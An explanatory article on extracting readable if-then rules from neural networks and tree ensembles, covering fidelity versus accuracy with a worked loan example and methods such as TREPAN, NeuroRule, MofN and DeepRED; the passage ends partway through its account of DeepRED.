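# Extracting readable rules from trained models and checking them against domain knowledge

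## What rule extraction is and how a rule base is judged

Rule extraction restates a trained predictive model as a list of if-then statements that people can read. The model is typically a neural network, which computes its predictions from a large number of numerical weights, or a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Such models often predict well, but nobody can follow them by reading through their parts, so they are called black-box models. The extracted rules form a rule base. Because the rule base is shorter than the model, it usually gives a different answer on some cases. The first extraction method for neural networks appeared in 1988. Research surged in the 1990s, slowed, and has since picked up again, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers.

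### Why people want rules

One reason to extract rules is to audit the model. People who have to rely on a model want to know how it arrives at its predictions. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave the example of medical diagnosis, where the system occupies a position of trust. Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004), in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, were particularly concerned about new situations, because a black-box model may make unreasonable predictions far from its training data, and its users cannot test it there beforehand. Users can inspect rules, however, because each rule's conditions show which cases it covers, including kinds of case that nobody has met yet.

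Other people care less about the model than about its subject. A network that predicts heart disease well may have learned a relationship that cardiologists had overlooked, and readable rules would let them examine it.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) points to a further, legal motive, the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Rules suit this purpose because the whole rule base describes the model, and the single rule that applies to a person can explain that person's result.

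An organisation may also want to replace the black box with the rules. The model that Brakke (2024) set out to build in *Simplifying Random Forests Through Post-Hoc Rule Extraction* would suit this purpose, since it was meant to be easier to understand than a random forest while keeping its predictive performance.

These purposes do not all require the same rules. An auditor needs rules that match the model, including its mistakes. An organisation that plans to replace the model wants correct rules, so it benefits if extraction removes those mistakes.

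### The parts of a rule base

A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, predict this". Each condition tests one input, such as "income below 30,000", and all the conditions must hold for the rule to apply. The length of a rule is the number of conditions it has.

A rule's performance is described by its coverage and its precision. Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule's conditions, regardless of the prediction. Precision is the share of those covered cases for which the prediction is right. Many papers call coverage "support", and *RCProb* (2026), which describes a method for extracting rules from tree ensembles, lists "rule accuracy" and "confidence" as other names for precision. Adding a condition can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged, and people add conditions in the hope of raising precision. Precision is unreliable for a rule that covers few cases. As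 *RCProb* points out, a search that picks rules for their precision on the training data tends to keep some that were precise there only by chance.

Rules can be combined as a set or as a list. In a rule set they have no order, and several may apply to the same case. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, Gamberger and Lavrač, 2012) gives an example with 18 people and the cars they drive. One rule assigns a sports car to a married male graduate without children, while another assigns him a mini, which is what he drives. A rule set therefore needs a way to settle conflicts, such as a vote. In a rule list the rules have a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides. This avoids conflicts but makes each rule harder to read on its own, since the fifth rule, for example, applies only to cases that none of the first four cover.

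Either arrangement can leave some cases that no rule covers. A default rule, which has no conditions, makes the prediction for them. According to the textbook chapter *Decision Rules*, it often predicts their most frequent class.

Size is usually measured by the number of rules and some measure of their length. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026), which compares rules drawn from tree ensembles, uses the number of rules and the width of the widest one. It also computes coverage for the whole rule set, defined as the share of cases to which at least one rule applies.

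### Ten loan applicants

Two further quantities apply to the whole rule base. Accuracy is the share of cases it predicts correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same prediction as the black-box model. A small invented example shows how the two can differ.

Suppose a bank has lent to ten people and knows what became of each loan. A black-box model has predicted the outcomes, and somebody has extracted a rule base from it that consists of one rule and a default rule:

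- If income is below 30,000 and the applicant has missed at least two payments, predict "not repay".
- Otherwise, predict "repay".

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Years in job | Outcome | Model | Rule base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0 | 6 | repaid | repay | repay |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 9 | repaid | repay | repay |
| 3 | 61 | 2 | 4 | repaid | repay | repay |
| 4 | 27 | 0 | 1 | repaid | repay | repay |
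| 5 | 24 | 3 | 1 | not repaid | not repay | not repay |
| 6 | 28 | 2 | 1 | not repaid | not repay | not repay |
| 7 | 22 | 4 | 1 | not repaid | not repay | not repay |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 7 | repaid | repay | not repay |
| 9 | 48 | 1 | 1 | not repaid | repay | repay |
| 10 | 26 | 3 | 5 | repaid | not repay | not repay |

The model is right on applicants 1 to 8 and wrong on applicants 9 and 10. The rule base agrees with the model on everyone except applicant 8, so its fidelity is 90%. It is therefore wrong on applicants 8, 9 and 10 and right on the other seven, so its accuracy is 70%.

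The rule with conditions covers five applicants (5, 6, 7, 8 and 10), so its coverage is 50%. Three of the five did not repay, so its precision is 60%. Some papers instead compute precision against the model's predictions, which gives 80% here because the model predicted "not repay" for four of the five. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists precision as one way to express the fidelity of a single rule. Anyone reading a table of rules needs to know whether precision was computed against the actual outcomes or the model's predictions.

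A third condition, "fewer than six years in the job", would exclude applicant 8 from the rule and raise fidelity to 100%, but it would also make the rule longer. The same trade-off occurs with real models. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that deeper trees would follow its black-box model more closely but produce more complex rules.

The rule base's accuracy equals the model's accuracy, minus the share of cases where the two differ and the model is right, plus the share where they differ and the rule base is right. In the example this is 80% − 10% + 0% = 70%. The two accuracies can therefore differ by at most the share of cases where the predictions differ, which is one minus the fidelity. *ReasonX* reports an accuracy of 85.1% for a gradient-boosting model and a fidelity of 92.1% for the decision tree that imitates it. If both figures come from the same cases, the tree's own accuracy must lie between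 about 77% and 93%, a wide range despite the seemingly high fidelity.

Inferring high fidelity from equal accuracy is weaker still. A different rule base could also be right on eight of the ten applicants but make its two mistakes on applicants 1 and 2. It would then match the model's accuracy but disagree with it on four people, for a fidelity of only 60%. Craven's thesis reports a milder case from practice, in diagnosing faults on telephone lines. Groups of neural networks were right on 65.3% of test cases and the trees extracted from them on 63.3%, yet the two agreed on only 89.3% of cases. The accuracy gap was only two points because most of the disagreements cancelled out. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes compact descriptions of what large pretrained networks compute, tests accuracy and agreement separately. A description must come within three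 percentage points of the network's accuracy and must also agree with it case by case more than chance would produce.

How to choose the cases on which to measure fidelity is a harder problem, with a literature of its own.

### Rules from a model and rules from data

Algorithms that learn rules directly from data are older than rule extraction and are still widely used. Rule extraction can use the same procedure, but it fits the rules to a trained model's predictions instead of the outcomes in the data. A simple model fitted to those predictions is called a surrogate.

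*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the surrogate's task formally, without using the true outcomes. Let f be the black-box model, T a candidate simple model and A a region of the input space. L(T, f, A) measures how badly T approximates f on A, and Ω(T) measures the complexity of T, for instance by its number of rules. Candidates with nearly the smallest L are good approximations, and those among them with low Ω count as explanations.

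An algorithm that learns from the outcomes in the table might produce a different rule, "if less than two years in the job, predict not repay". This rule is right on nine applicants, all except applicant 4, and agrees with the model on seven. Ten cases are far too few to justify preferring it in practice. It would also be a seriously misleading description of the model, since nothing in the table suggests that the model counts a short time in the job against an applicant. *ReasonX* gives a real example, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. For one person, a tree learned from the data and a surrogate of the boosting model gave the same correct answer. Both used capital gains, but the first also used age and the second also used education.

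Craven's reason for extracting rules from a black-box model, rather than learning them directly from data, was that networks generalise better on some problems and a surrogate can keep part of that advantage. On heart-disease data, his extracted trees classified 83.2% of test cases correctly, against 74.6% for C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly. The extracted trees beat C4.5 in all six domains he tried, but he had picked those domains because networks did well in them. The results therefore show that the advantage can occur but give little indication of how often.

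More recent evidence suggests that a black-box model may predict only slightly better than a readable one fitted directly to the outcomes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares the two, using a sum of smooth curves rather than rules as the readable model. The black box had a 0.917 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 0.900 for the readable model. Whether that gap justifies training a black box and then extracting rules from it depends on how serious errors would be. An auditor doesn't have this choice, because the auditor has to describe a model that is already in use.

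### The taxonomy of 1995

By the mid-1990s there were enough rule extraction methods to need a classification scheme, and the one Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* is still the usual one. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list its five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, whether it requires a special network or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and how much computation the method needs.

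Later surveys mostly classify methods by how much they use the model's internal parts. Pedagogical methods only feed the model inputs, record its predictions and look for rules that connect the two. Decompositional methods find rules for each unit of the network separately, then chain them together to link the inputs to the final output. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches by examining the units but producing rules that go directly from input to output.

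A network in Craven's thesis is small enough to show the difference. It has five yes-or-no inputs and one output unit. The unit adds 6 if input 1 is on, 4 if input 2 is on and 4 if input 3 is on, ignores input 4, subtracts 4 if input 5 is on, and answers yes when the total exceeds 9. A pedagogical method could try all 32 combinations of inputs and summarise the answers. A decompositional method can reason from the weights. Inputs 2 and 3 together give only 8, so input 1 must be on. After that, either input 2 or input 3 is enough if input 5 is off, and the unit needs both if input 5 is on. The two routes lead to the same three rules, with perfect fidelity:

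- If inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on, answer yes.
- If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, answer yes.
- If inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off, answer yes.

Larger models cannot be treated this exhaustively. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion possible combinations, and in a network with several layers, some units take the outputs of other units as their inputs.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues liken this distinction to the current one between "model-agnostic" methods, which work on any model, and "model-specific" ones. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026) describes a tool that applies the distinction by checking whether it can access a model's internal layers. If it can't, it fits rules using only the inputs and the model's predictions.

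The 1995 scheme has four criteria for rule quality. Accuracy and fidelity are the quantities from the loan example. Rules are consistent if those extracted after the network is retrained give the same predictions as before. Consistency is less strict than stability, which requires the rules themselves to be the same, because two quite different rule bases can make the same predictions. The last criterion is comprehensibility, which researchers have mostly measured by the number of rules and conditions.

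### Comprehensible, justifiable, plausible

Size is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for how well a person understands a rule. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim distinguish three meanings of "interpretable" and define each by comparing two models.

A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. It is more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right.

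Their example of a model that is easy to understand but doesn't fit domain knowledge predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone with a calendar can apply it correctly, but it fits nothing known about the weather. Because it is so short, it would also score well on a count of rules and conditions.

The constraints behind justifiability can be specific. A lending expert might require that a higher income, with everything else equal, never change a prediction from "repay" to "not repay". Some constraints are strict and others are only preferences. They depend on what the user knows and believes, so a rule base may be more justifiable to one expert than to another.

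A plausible rule must do more than avoid contradicting what users know. The forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is simple and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, users must understand a rule before they can compare it with what they know, and they will not find it plausible if it contradicts that knowledge. Their experiments did not clearly support the idea that shorter rules are more plausible.

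The loan rule should do well under all three definitions. Its two conditions are easy to apply, lenders would expect a low income and missed payments to count against an applicant, and hardly anyone would find the combination strange. However, the rule does not match how the model treats applicant 8.

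## Extracting rules by querying the model

The loan example doesn't explain why the model predicts that applicant 8 will repay. Like applicant 6, applicant 8 has a low income and two missed payments, but has held the same job for seven years instead of one. Anyone with access to the model can test whether time in the job affects the prediction by entering a copy of applicant 8 with only one year in it. No such person has applied for a loan, so nobody knows whether they would repay, but fitting a surrogate requires only the model's prediction.

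Querying methods, which the 1995 taxonomy calls pedagogical, run the model thousands of times and fit rules to the results. Researchers call a model used this way an oracle.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). TREPAN builds a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of tests until each case reaches a leaf with a prediction. Ordinary tree-learning programs choose each test using only the training cases that reach that point, so tests deep in the tree are based on very few cases. TREPAN generates more cases and queries the trained network for its predictions on them.

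It begins by replacing the outcomes in the training data with the network's predictions. It also estimates how often each value of each input occurs, using counts for categories and a smooth curve for numbers. The tree grows from a single leaf.

At each branch it examines, TREPAN draws extra cases that satisfy every test leading there. If the branch covers applicants with an income below 30,000 and at least two missed payments, TREPAN draws an income from the part of the income distribution below 30,000, a number of missed payments from the part at two or above, and the years in the job from the whole distribution. It then records the network's prediction for this invented applicant. In the 1996 experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases, real and invented combined, to choose a test. Craven raised the minimum to 10,000 in his thesis.

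TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the cases by predicted class, then tries to improve it by adding others. The result is an m-of-n test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of the n listed conditions. For example, the search can move from "at least two of A and B" to "at least two of A, B and C", which is easier to pass, or to "at least three of A, B and C", which is harder. The thesis version rejects additions that make no statistically significant difference to how the cases divide.

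Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands the leaf where the tree has the most fidelity to gain. For each leaf N it computes

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(N) is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 60% of cases arrive at one leaf, where fidelity is 95%, and 10% arrive at another, where fidelity is 60%. The scores are 0.03 and 0.04, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first. In Craven's experiments this order gave about the same fidelity as growing the tree one level at a time. Its main benefit was finer control over size, since a user can stop after any number of tests.

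TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when the network almost certainly makes the same prediction throughout the leaf's region. Craven derived that, if every case so far has the same prediction, establishing this takes z²(1 − ε)/ε cases, where ε is the share of exceptions TREPAN tolerates and z depends on the required confidence. With 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and TREPAN needs 52 cases. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which was 15 tests in the 1996 experiments.

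Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, which learned trees from the outcomes.

| Task | Inputs | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree | Tests in C4.5 tree |
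|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, but one m-of-n test can list several conditions. Only the protein-coding tree had fewer conditions than C4.5's, with 36 compared to 155.

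On promoters, the tree agreed with the true answers more often than with the network. Craven attributes this to the network giving weight to many of the 57 inputs, which a small tree cannot reproduce.

### From a tree to rules

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule. The tests along the path, joined by "and", are its conditions, and the leaf supplies the prediction.

For example, a tree with two tests exactly reproduces the small network from Craven's thesis, which has five yes-or-no inputs. The tree first tests whether input 1 is on, and predicts "no" if it is off. If input 1 is on, the tree tests whether at least two of three conditions hold: input 2 is on, input 3 is on, and input 5 is off. It predicts "yes" if this second test passes and "no" otherwise. The path to "yes" becomes three rules, one for each pair of conditions in this m-of-n test. The same three rules follow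 from the network's weights.

The conversion can make a short tree long. A single test that requires five of ten conditions turns into 252 rules.

Trees have an advantage over rules built one at a time. Every case follows exactly one path, so paths never conflict and every case gets a prediction. Craven had earlier worked on a method that extracted rules directly. He moved to trees partly because regions that no rule covers become harder to find as rules accumulate.

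### Evolving rules

TREPAN keeps each test once it has chosen it, even if a different first test would have led to a better tree. Evolutionary methods instead revise complete candidates. They start with a population of random ones, score each, and produce new candidates by combining good ones (crossover) and making random changes (mutation).

In *The Truth is in There*, Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004) tested a method of this kind called G-REX. Its candidates can be trees or expressions made of comparisons joined by "and" and "or". A candidate's score is its agreement with the black-box model minus a penalty for length, so the user can get shorter rules by raising the penalty.

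Their task was to predict, four weeks ahead, whether advertising would produce a "good week" for a make of car. A week was good if a measure such as the share of interviewees who named that make first was higher than in two thirds of the training weeks. They trained on 100 weeks and tested on 50. Averaged over four makes, the rules extracted from neural networks were right in 85% of the test weeks, compared with 82% for the networks themselves and 62% for trees that the program C5.0 learned from the outcomes.

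For Hyundai, the rule was right in 94% of weeks and the networks in 74%. The rule would be useful for forecasting, but it describes the networks poorly, because a 20-point gap in accuracy means the two disagreed in at least a fifth of the weeks. Johansson and colleagues gave no fidelity figures and relied on the generally similar accuracies.

An expression that G-REX evolved for Toyota contains an "or", so it amounts to two rules. One requires a television-spending figure to be above 10,596 and also above 933. The second condition is redundant, which can easily happen with random search.

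### NeuroRule

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) discards mutations that produce redundant or contradictory conditions. It builds on *EVOTER* (2022), which evolves rule sets from the outcomes in the data. The NeuroRule of the 1990s, which derived rules from a network's hidden units, is an unrelated method. Others have used evolutionary search on models that predict company defaults.

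Each candidate in NeuroRule is a whole rule set. Each rule has one or more conditions, a predicted class and a coefficient that weights its vote. When several rules apply to a case, the class with the largest total weight wins. Each rule set also has a default rule. A condition compares an input with a fixed threshold or with another input, and the inputs may be multiplied by a number or raised to a power. Such a condition can be much harder to read than "income below 30,000".

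Crossover combines two parent rule sets by joining the upper part of one list to the lower part of the other, picking rules at random from both, or merging rules that predict the same class. Mutation can change a threshold or comparison sign within a condition, add or remove conditions in a rule, or add, remove or reorder whole rules. Each run evolves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations.

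NeuroRule can optimize for both fidelity to the network (which Kodavanti and colleagues call accuracy) and a low total number of conditions. It favors rule sets that no other candidate beats on one objective without doing worse on the other, rather than adding the two objectives into one score. The population therefore keeps a range of compromises, from long, faithful rule sets to short, less faithful ones.

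They tested it on three medical datasets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each, they trained a network with two hidden layers on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data (cases without extreme values). They then measured accuracy on held-out cases from the middle and on the remaining cases, the tails, which they call out-of-distribution. The table gives averages over ten runs with both objectives, using the rule set from each run that was most accurate on the middle cases.

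| Dataset | Share in the middle | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, tails | Rules, tails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer | 90% | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 98.7% | 93.0% | 2.5 |
| Heart disease | 80% | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 7.0 |
| Heart disease | 90% | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 |
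| Heart disease | 95% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 84.4% | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | 80% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 5.8 |
| Diabetes | 90% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 |
| Diabetes | 95% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 71.2% | 10.1 |

The clearest benefit of the second objective is smaller rule sets. With agreement as the only objective, NeuroRule's rule sets had between 39 and 197 conditions on average. Adding the second objective cut this to between 1.5 and 14. Accuracy hardly suffered, rising in eight of the eighteen comparisons, falling in nine and staying the same in one. Kodavanti and colleagues say that the shorter rule sets generally performed better, but their own figures for NeuroRule don't show this.

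In the tails, the rules were more accurate than the network in seven of nine settings. Kodavanti and colleagues think that short rules capture general principles, while the network fits details of its training data. They may be right, but these tails come from the same datasets as the middle, and a new hospital or population could differ in other ways.

With the 80% split on breast cancer, the accuracies of the rules and the network differ by almost 17 points, so the two must disagree on at least that share of the extreme cases. An auditor who relied on the rules would not see that the network does badly on these cases. Fidelity on held-out cases would show how much the rules and the network disagree elsewhere, but the results include only accuracy.

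It is also unclear how much the network contributed. With agreement as the only objective, NeuroRule was more accurate than EVOTER in 15 of 18 comparisons, which suggests that a network's predictions are a less noisy target than the outcomes. With both objectives, it was ahead in only 8 of 18. Someone who wants a short, accurate rule set and has the outcomes may therefore gain little by training a network first.

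For the last experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the training data were no longer available. They invented as many cases as the original dataset contained, drawing each input at random between its lowest and highest value, and evolved rules from the network's predictions for these cases. This still requires knowing the range of every input. Median accuracy fell in all nine settings, by between 0.7 and 7.5 points compared with rules evolved on the real inputs. They attribute the drop to the network being inaccurate where it had little training data, since the rules now imitate it there too. If so, some of the accuracy was lost because the rules imitate the network more completely, including its mistakes.

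### Rules for single predictions

A person who has been refused a loan may need only the rule behind that refusal. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a method for finding conditions under which the model's prediction rarely changes, even when other inputs do. For applicant 10, who the model predicts will not repay, the method might fix "income below 30,000", vary the other inputs, and count how often the model's prediction stays the same. That share is the rule's precision, and the method adds conditions until it reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. Among the rules that reach this level, the method selects for high coverage, meaning that the rule applies to many applicants.

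LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an evolutionary search to generate cases similar to the applicant, some with the same prediction and some with a different one. It then fits a small decision tree to these cases. The applicant's path through the tree is the rule, and nearby paths with a different prediction show which changes would alter the result. The rule may fail for people unlike the applicant.

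A collection of local rules can be combined into a rule base. GLocalX, which Setzu and colleagues published in 2021, repeatedly merges the sets of rules that cover the most similar cases. It replaces overlapping rules with a more general rule if they make the same prediction, and narrows them to reduce the conflict if they don't. It keeps a merger only if the result balances fidelity and length better. The merged rules can only reflect the cases that were explained at the start, so a group missing from those cases may also be missing from the rule base.

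### Where querying fails

Invented cases may be impossible. If a program draws age and years in the job separately, it will produce some 25-year-olds with 20 years in the job. The model still makes predictions for them, and the extraction method may produce rules that describe those predictions.

Invented cases lowered TREPAN's fidelity on Craven's telephone-fault data, where many inputs depend on one another. Fidelity there rose from 89.3% to over 95% when TREPAN used only the real training data, but the same change clearly lowered fidelity on three of his other five tasks. TREPAN tries to capture some of the dependence between inputs by re-estimating their distributions within a branch, but this made almost no difference on any of the six tasks. Drawing every value in an input's range with equal probability did considerably worse on three of them, and worst on the telephone data.

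Real cases with unknown outcomes are a better source of queries where they exist. Biologists, for example, have large amounts of DNA of unknown function, which is useless for ordinary training but suitable for queries.

Rare cases cause a different problem. TREPAN's score gives the same priority to a leaf that receives half of all cases and matches the model on 99% of them as to one that receives 0.5% of cases and matches the model on none. This makes sense for raising overall fidelity, but an auditor may care most about the small group. Sampling can also miss exceptions within a leaf. If the model treats 3% of the cases there differently, 52 random draws will include none of them about one time in five.

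Both problems get worse as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a model has 20 inputs and realistic values fill half of each input's range. If a program draws each input independently across its full range, only about one case in a million will be realistic on all 20. More queries also cannot help when the form of the rules limits how well they can match the model. On the promoter data, which has 57 inputs, larger trees brought no appreciable gain in fidelity.

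Bondarenko and Aleksejeva (2018), in *Methodology for Knowledge Extraction from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, rated the main approaches based on published work. They ranked querying methods highest for portability across models, but expected more precise rules from methods that use the network's internal structure.

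## Reading rules out of a neural network's units

A network's weights determine its prediction for every possible input, including rare cases that a querying method may never generate. The decompositional methods of the 1995 taxonomy therefore find rules for each unit inside the network and chain them together.

A unit multiplies each incoming value by a weight and adds up the results. In the networks of the 1990s, an S-shaped function usually turned this total into the unit's activation, a number close to 1 if the total was well above a threshold and close to 0 if it was well below. If we treat every activation as exactly 0 or 1, we can read the unit as a yes-or-no test. Extracting its rules then means finding the combinations of inputs that push the total past the threshold.

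### Searching every combination

The direct way to extract rules from a unit is to try every combination of its inputs. Saito and Nakano published such a method in 1988, and Fu published another in 1991. Towell and Shavlik (1993) call this approach SUBSET in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, where they compare their own version of it with a faster method.

The single unit in Craven's small network has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9. SUBSET first looks for sets of positive weights that add up to more than 9. It finds inputs 1 and 2 (10), inputs 1 and 3 (10), and all three together (14). For each set, it then looks for negative weights that could bring the total to 9 or less. Input 5 would reduce 10 to 6, so the rules for the two pairs also require input 5 to be off. It would only reduce 14 to 10, so the rule for all three inputs doesn't. These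 are the same three rules as before.

Each extra input doubles the number of sets of inputs. A unit with 10 yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 sets, and one with 20 has over a million. Towell and Shavlik's network for recognising promoters has 228 inputs, four for each of 57 DNA positions. A unit connected to all of them would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ sets.

Every practical version therefore limits the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik instead capped the number of rules per unit and got 322 rules for promoters. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe other methods that try only combinations of conditions found in the data.

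Many of SUBSET's rules were also repetitive, since a single m-of-n test could replace several of them. Looking directly for m-of-n rules doesn't by itself reduce the search. *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* calculates that a unit with 10 inputs has 393,660 possible rules of this kind, and one with 20 inputs has over 46 billion. A method has to use the unit's weights to eliminate most of them.

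### MofN on one unit

Towell and Shavlik's faster method, MofN, treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. Their 1991 paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates it on a unit with seven yes-or-no inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The weights on A, C and F are near 6, and the weights on B, D, E and G are near 1.

MofN first groups the weights by repeatedly merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. It then replaces every weight with its group's average. A, C and F now have a weight of 6.1 each, and the other four have 1.1 each.

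It then checks whether each group can change the result. Only the number of active inputs in each group matters, so there are 20 combinations to consider instead of 128.

| Large inputs on | Total with no small inputs on | Total with all four small inputs on | Unit (threshold 10.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

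One large input falls just short of the threshold even with all four small ones on, and two large inputs are enough with none of the small ones on. The small weights therefore never change the result, so MofN removes them and the unit reduces to "at least two of A, C and F". If there were a fifth small input, one large input and all the small ones would total 11.6, enough to pass the threshold, and the rule would need a second part to cover that case.

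Few units are this tidy, and MofN has further steps for the others. It sets each group's contribution to zero on every training case and drops the groups that never make a difference. Because averaging and dropping weights can change when a unit switches on, it then freezes the remaining weights and retrains the thresholds. Finally it writes each unit as a weighted rule and simplifies it where possible. For example, suppose a unit is on if 5.1 times the number of active inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. MofN rewrites this as three rules:

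- At least two of B, C, D and E are on.
- At least one of B, C, D and E is on, and at least two of X, Y and Z.
- X, Y and Z are all on.

If a unit would need more than five such rules, MofN leaves the weighted version as it is.

### What MofN needs from the network

The reduction to "at least two of A, C and F" depends on activations being close to 0 or 1. Suppose A, C and F are themselves hidden units, each with an activation of 0.45. Rounding sets all three to 0, so the rule predicts that the unit is off. But they contribute 8.2 to the total, and when the four small inputs are on, the total reaches 12.6, which turns the unit on. Towell and Shavlik reduce this problem by making the S-shaped function steeper when they retrain the thresholds.

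The weights must also fall into groups of similar values. If the three large weights were 6.1, 5.2 and 4.3, MofN would not merge any of them, leaving the reader with a weighted sum. Forcing them into one group would replace each with their average, 5.2. Any two would then total 10.4, which is below the threshold, although the original weights of 6.1 and 5.2 total 11.3, which is above it.

Towell and Shavlik met these requirements by starting from an expert's rules. Their program KBANN turns the rules into a network with a unit for each concept, large weights for the connections that the rules mention and small weights for the rest. Ordinary training then corrects the weights. The units start with names, which the extracted rules can use if training hasn't changed what the units respond to. According to Towell and Shavlik, networks that don't start this way violate the method's assumptions.

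Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, gives each unit a range of possible activations instead of rounding them. To test a rule, his method can assume that the conditions hold but the network makes the opposite prediction, then use linear programming to narrow the ranges step by step. If no possible activations remain, the rule holds for every input that meets its conditions. This is a much stronger guarantee than agreement on a sample of cases, but someone still has to propose the rules.

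### How well MofN worked

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on promoters and on splice junctions, the points in DNA that mark where the cell cuts superfluous stretches out of the RNA copy before making a protein. On the training cases, MofN's rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with about 87% and 86% for SUBSET. On new cases, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the network for promoters and slightly more accurate for splice junctions.

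MofN's rules agreed with the network much less often when the network was wrong. They gave the same wrong answer in only 10% of those cases for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik think that removing small weights also removes accidental patterns from the training data. An auditor who relied on these rules would miss most of the network's mistakes.

A network trained on all the data yielded nine promoter rules, far fewer than SUBSET's 322, although Towell and Shavlik admit that they are "somewhat murky" because several still contain weights. The nine rules also differ from the expert's starting rules, which required particular DNA letters thought to affect how the molecule twists. Neither the trained network nor a program that revised the rules without using a network used these requirements. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that those positions matter less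 than biologists had supposed.

The researchers tested MofN on two artificial problems whose correct rules were known, so they could compare the extracted rules with them. They damaged the correct rules, for instance by deleting or swapping conditions, then built networks from the damaged versions and trained them. On the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules in four of five variants and added a few useless conditions in the fifth. On the second, the network failed to learn even its training cases in seven of fifteen variants, but MofN recovered the correct rules in every variant where the network learned the problem. MofN can therefore find the right rules if the network has learned them, at least on small problems where the network starts from nearly correct knowledge.

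### DeepRED and the cost of substitution

Modern networks usually start from random weights and have several hidden layers. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends CRED, an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer, to networks of any depth. It runs the training data through the network, records every unit's activations and fits decision trees to them instead of searching the weights.

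DeepRED works backwards from the prediction. The first tree predicts the output from the last hidden layer and might produce the rule "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, predict class 1". DeepRED then fits another tree to predict whether unit 2 is above 0.5 from the layer before. It repeats this for each condition, layer by layer, until the conditions are about the original inputs. Because the trees choose their own thresholds, activations no longer have to be close to 0 or 1.

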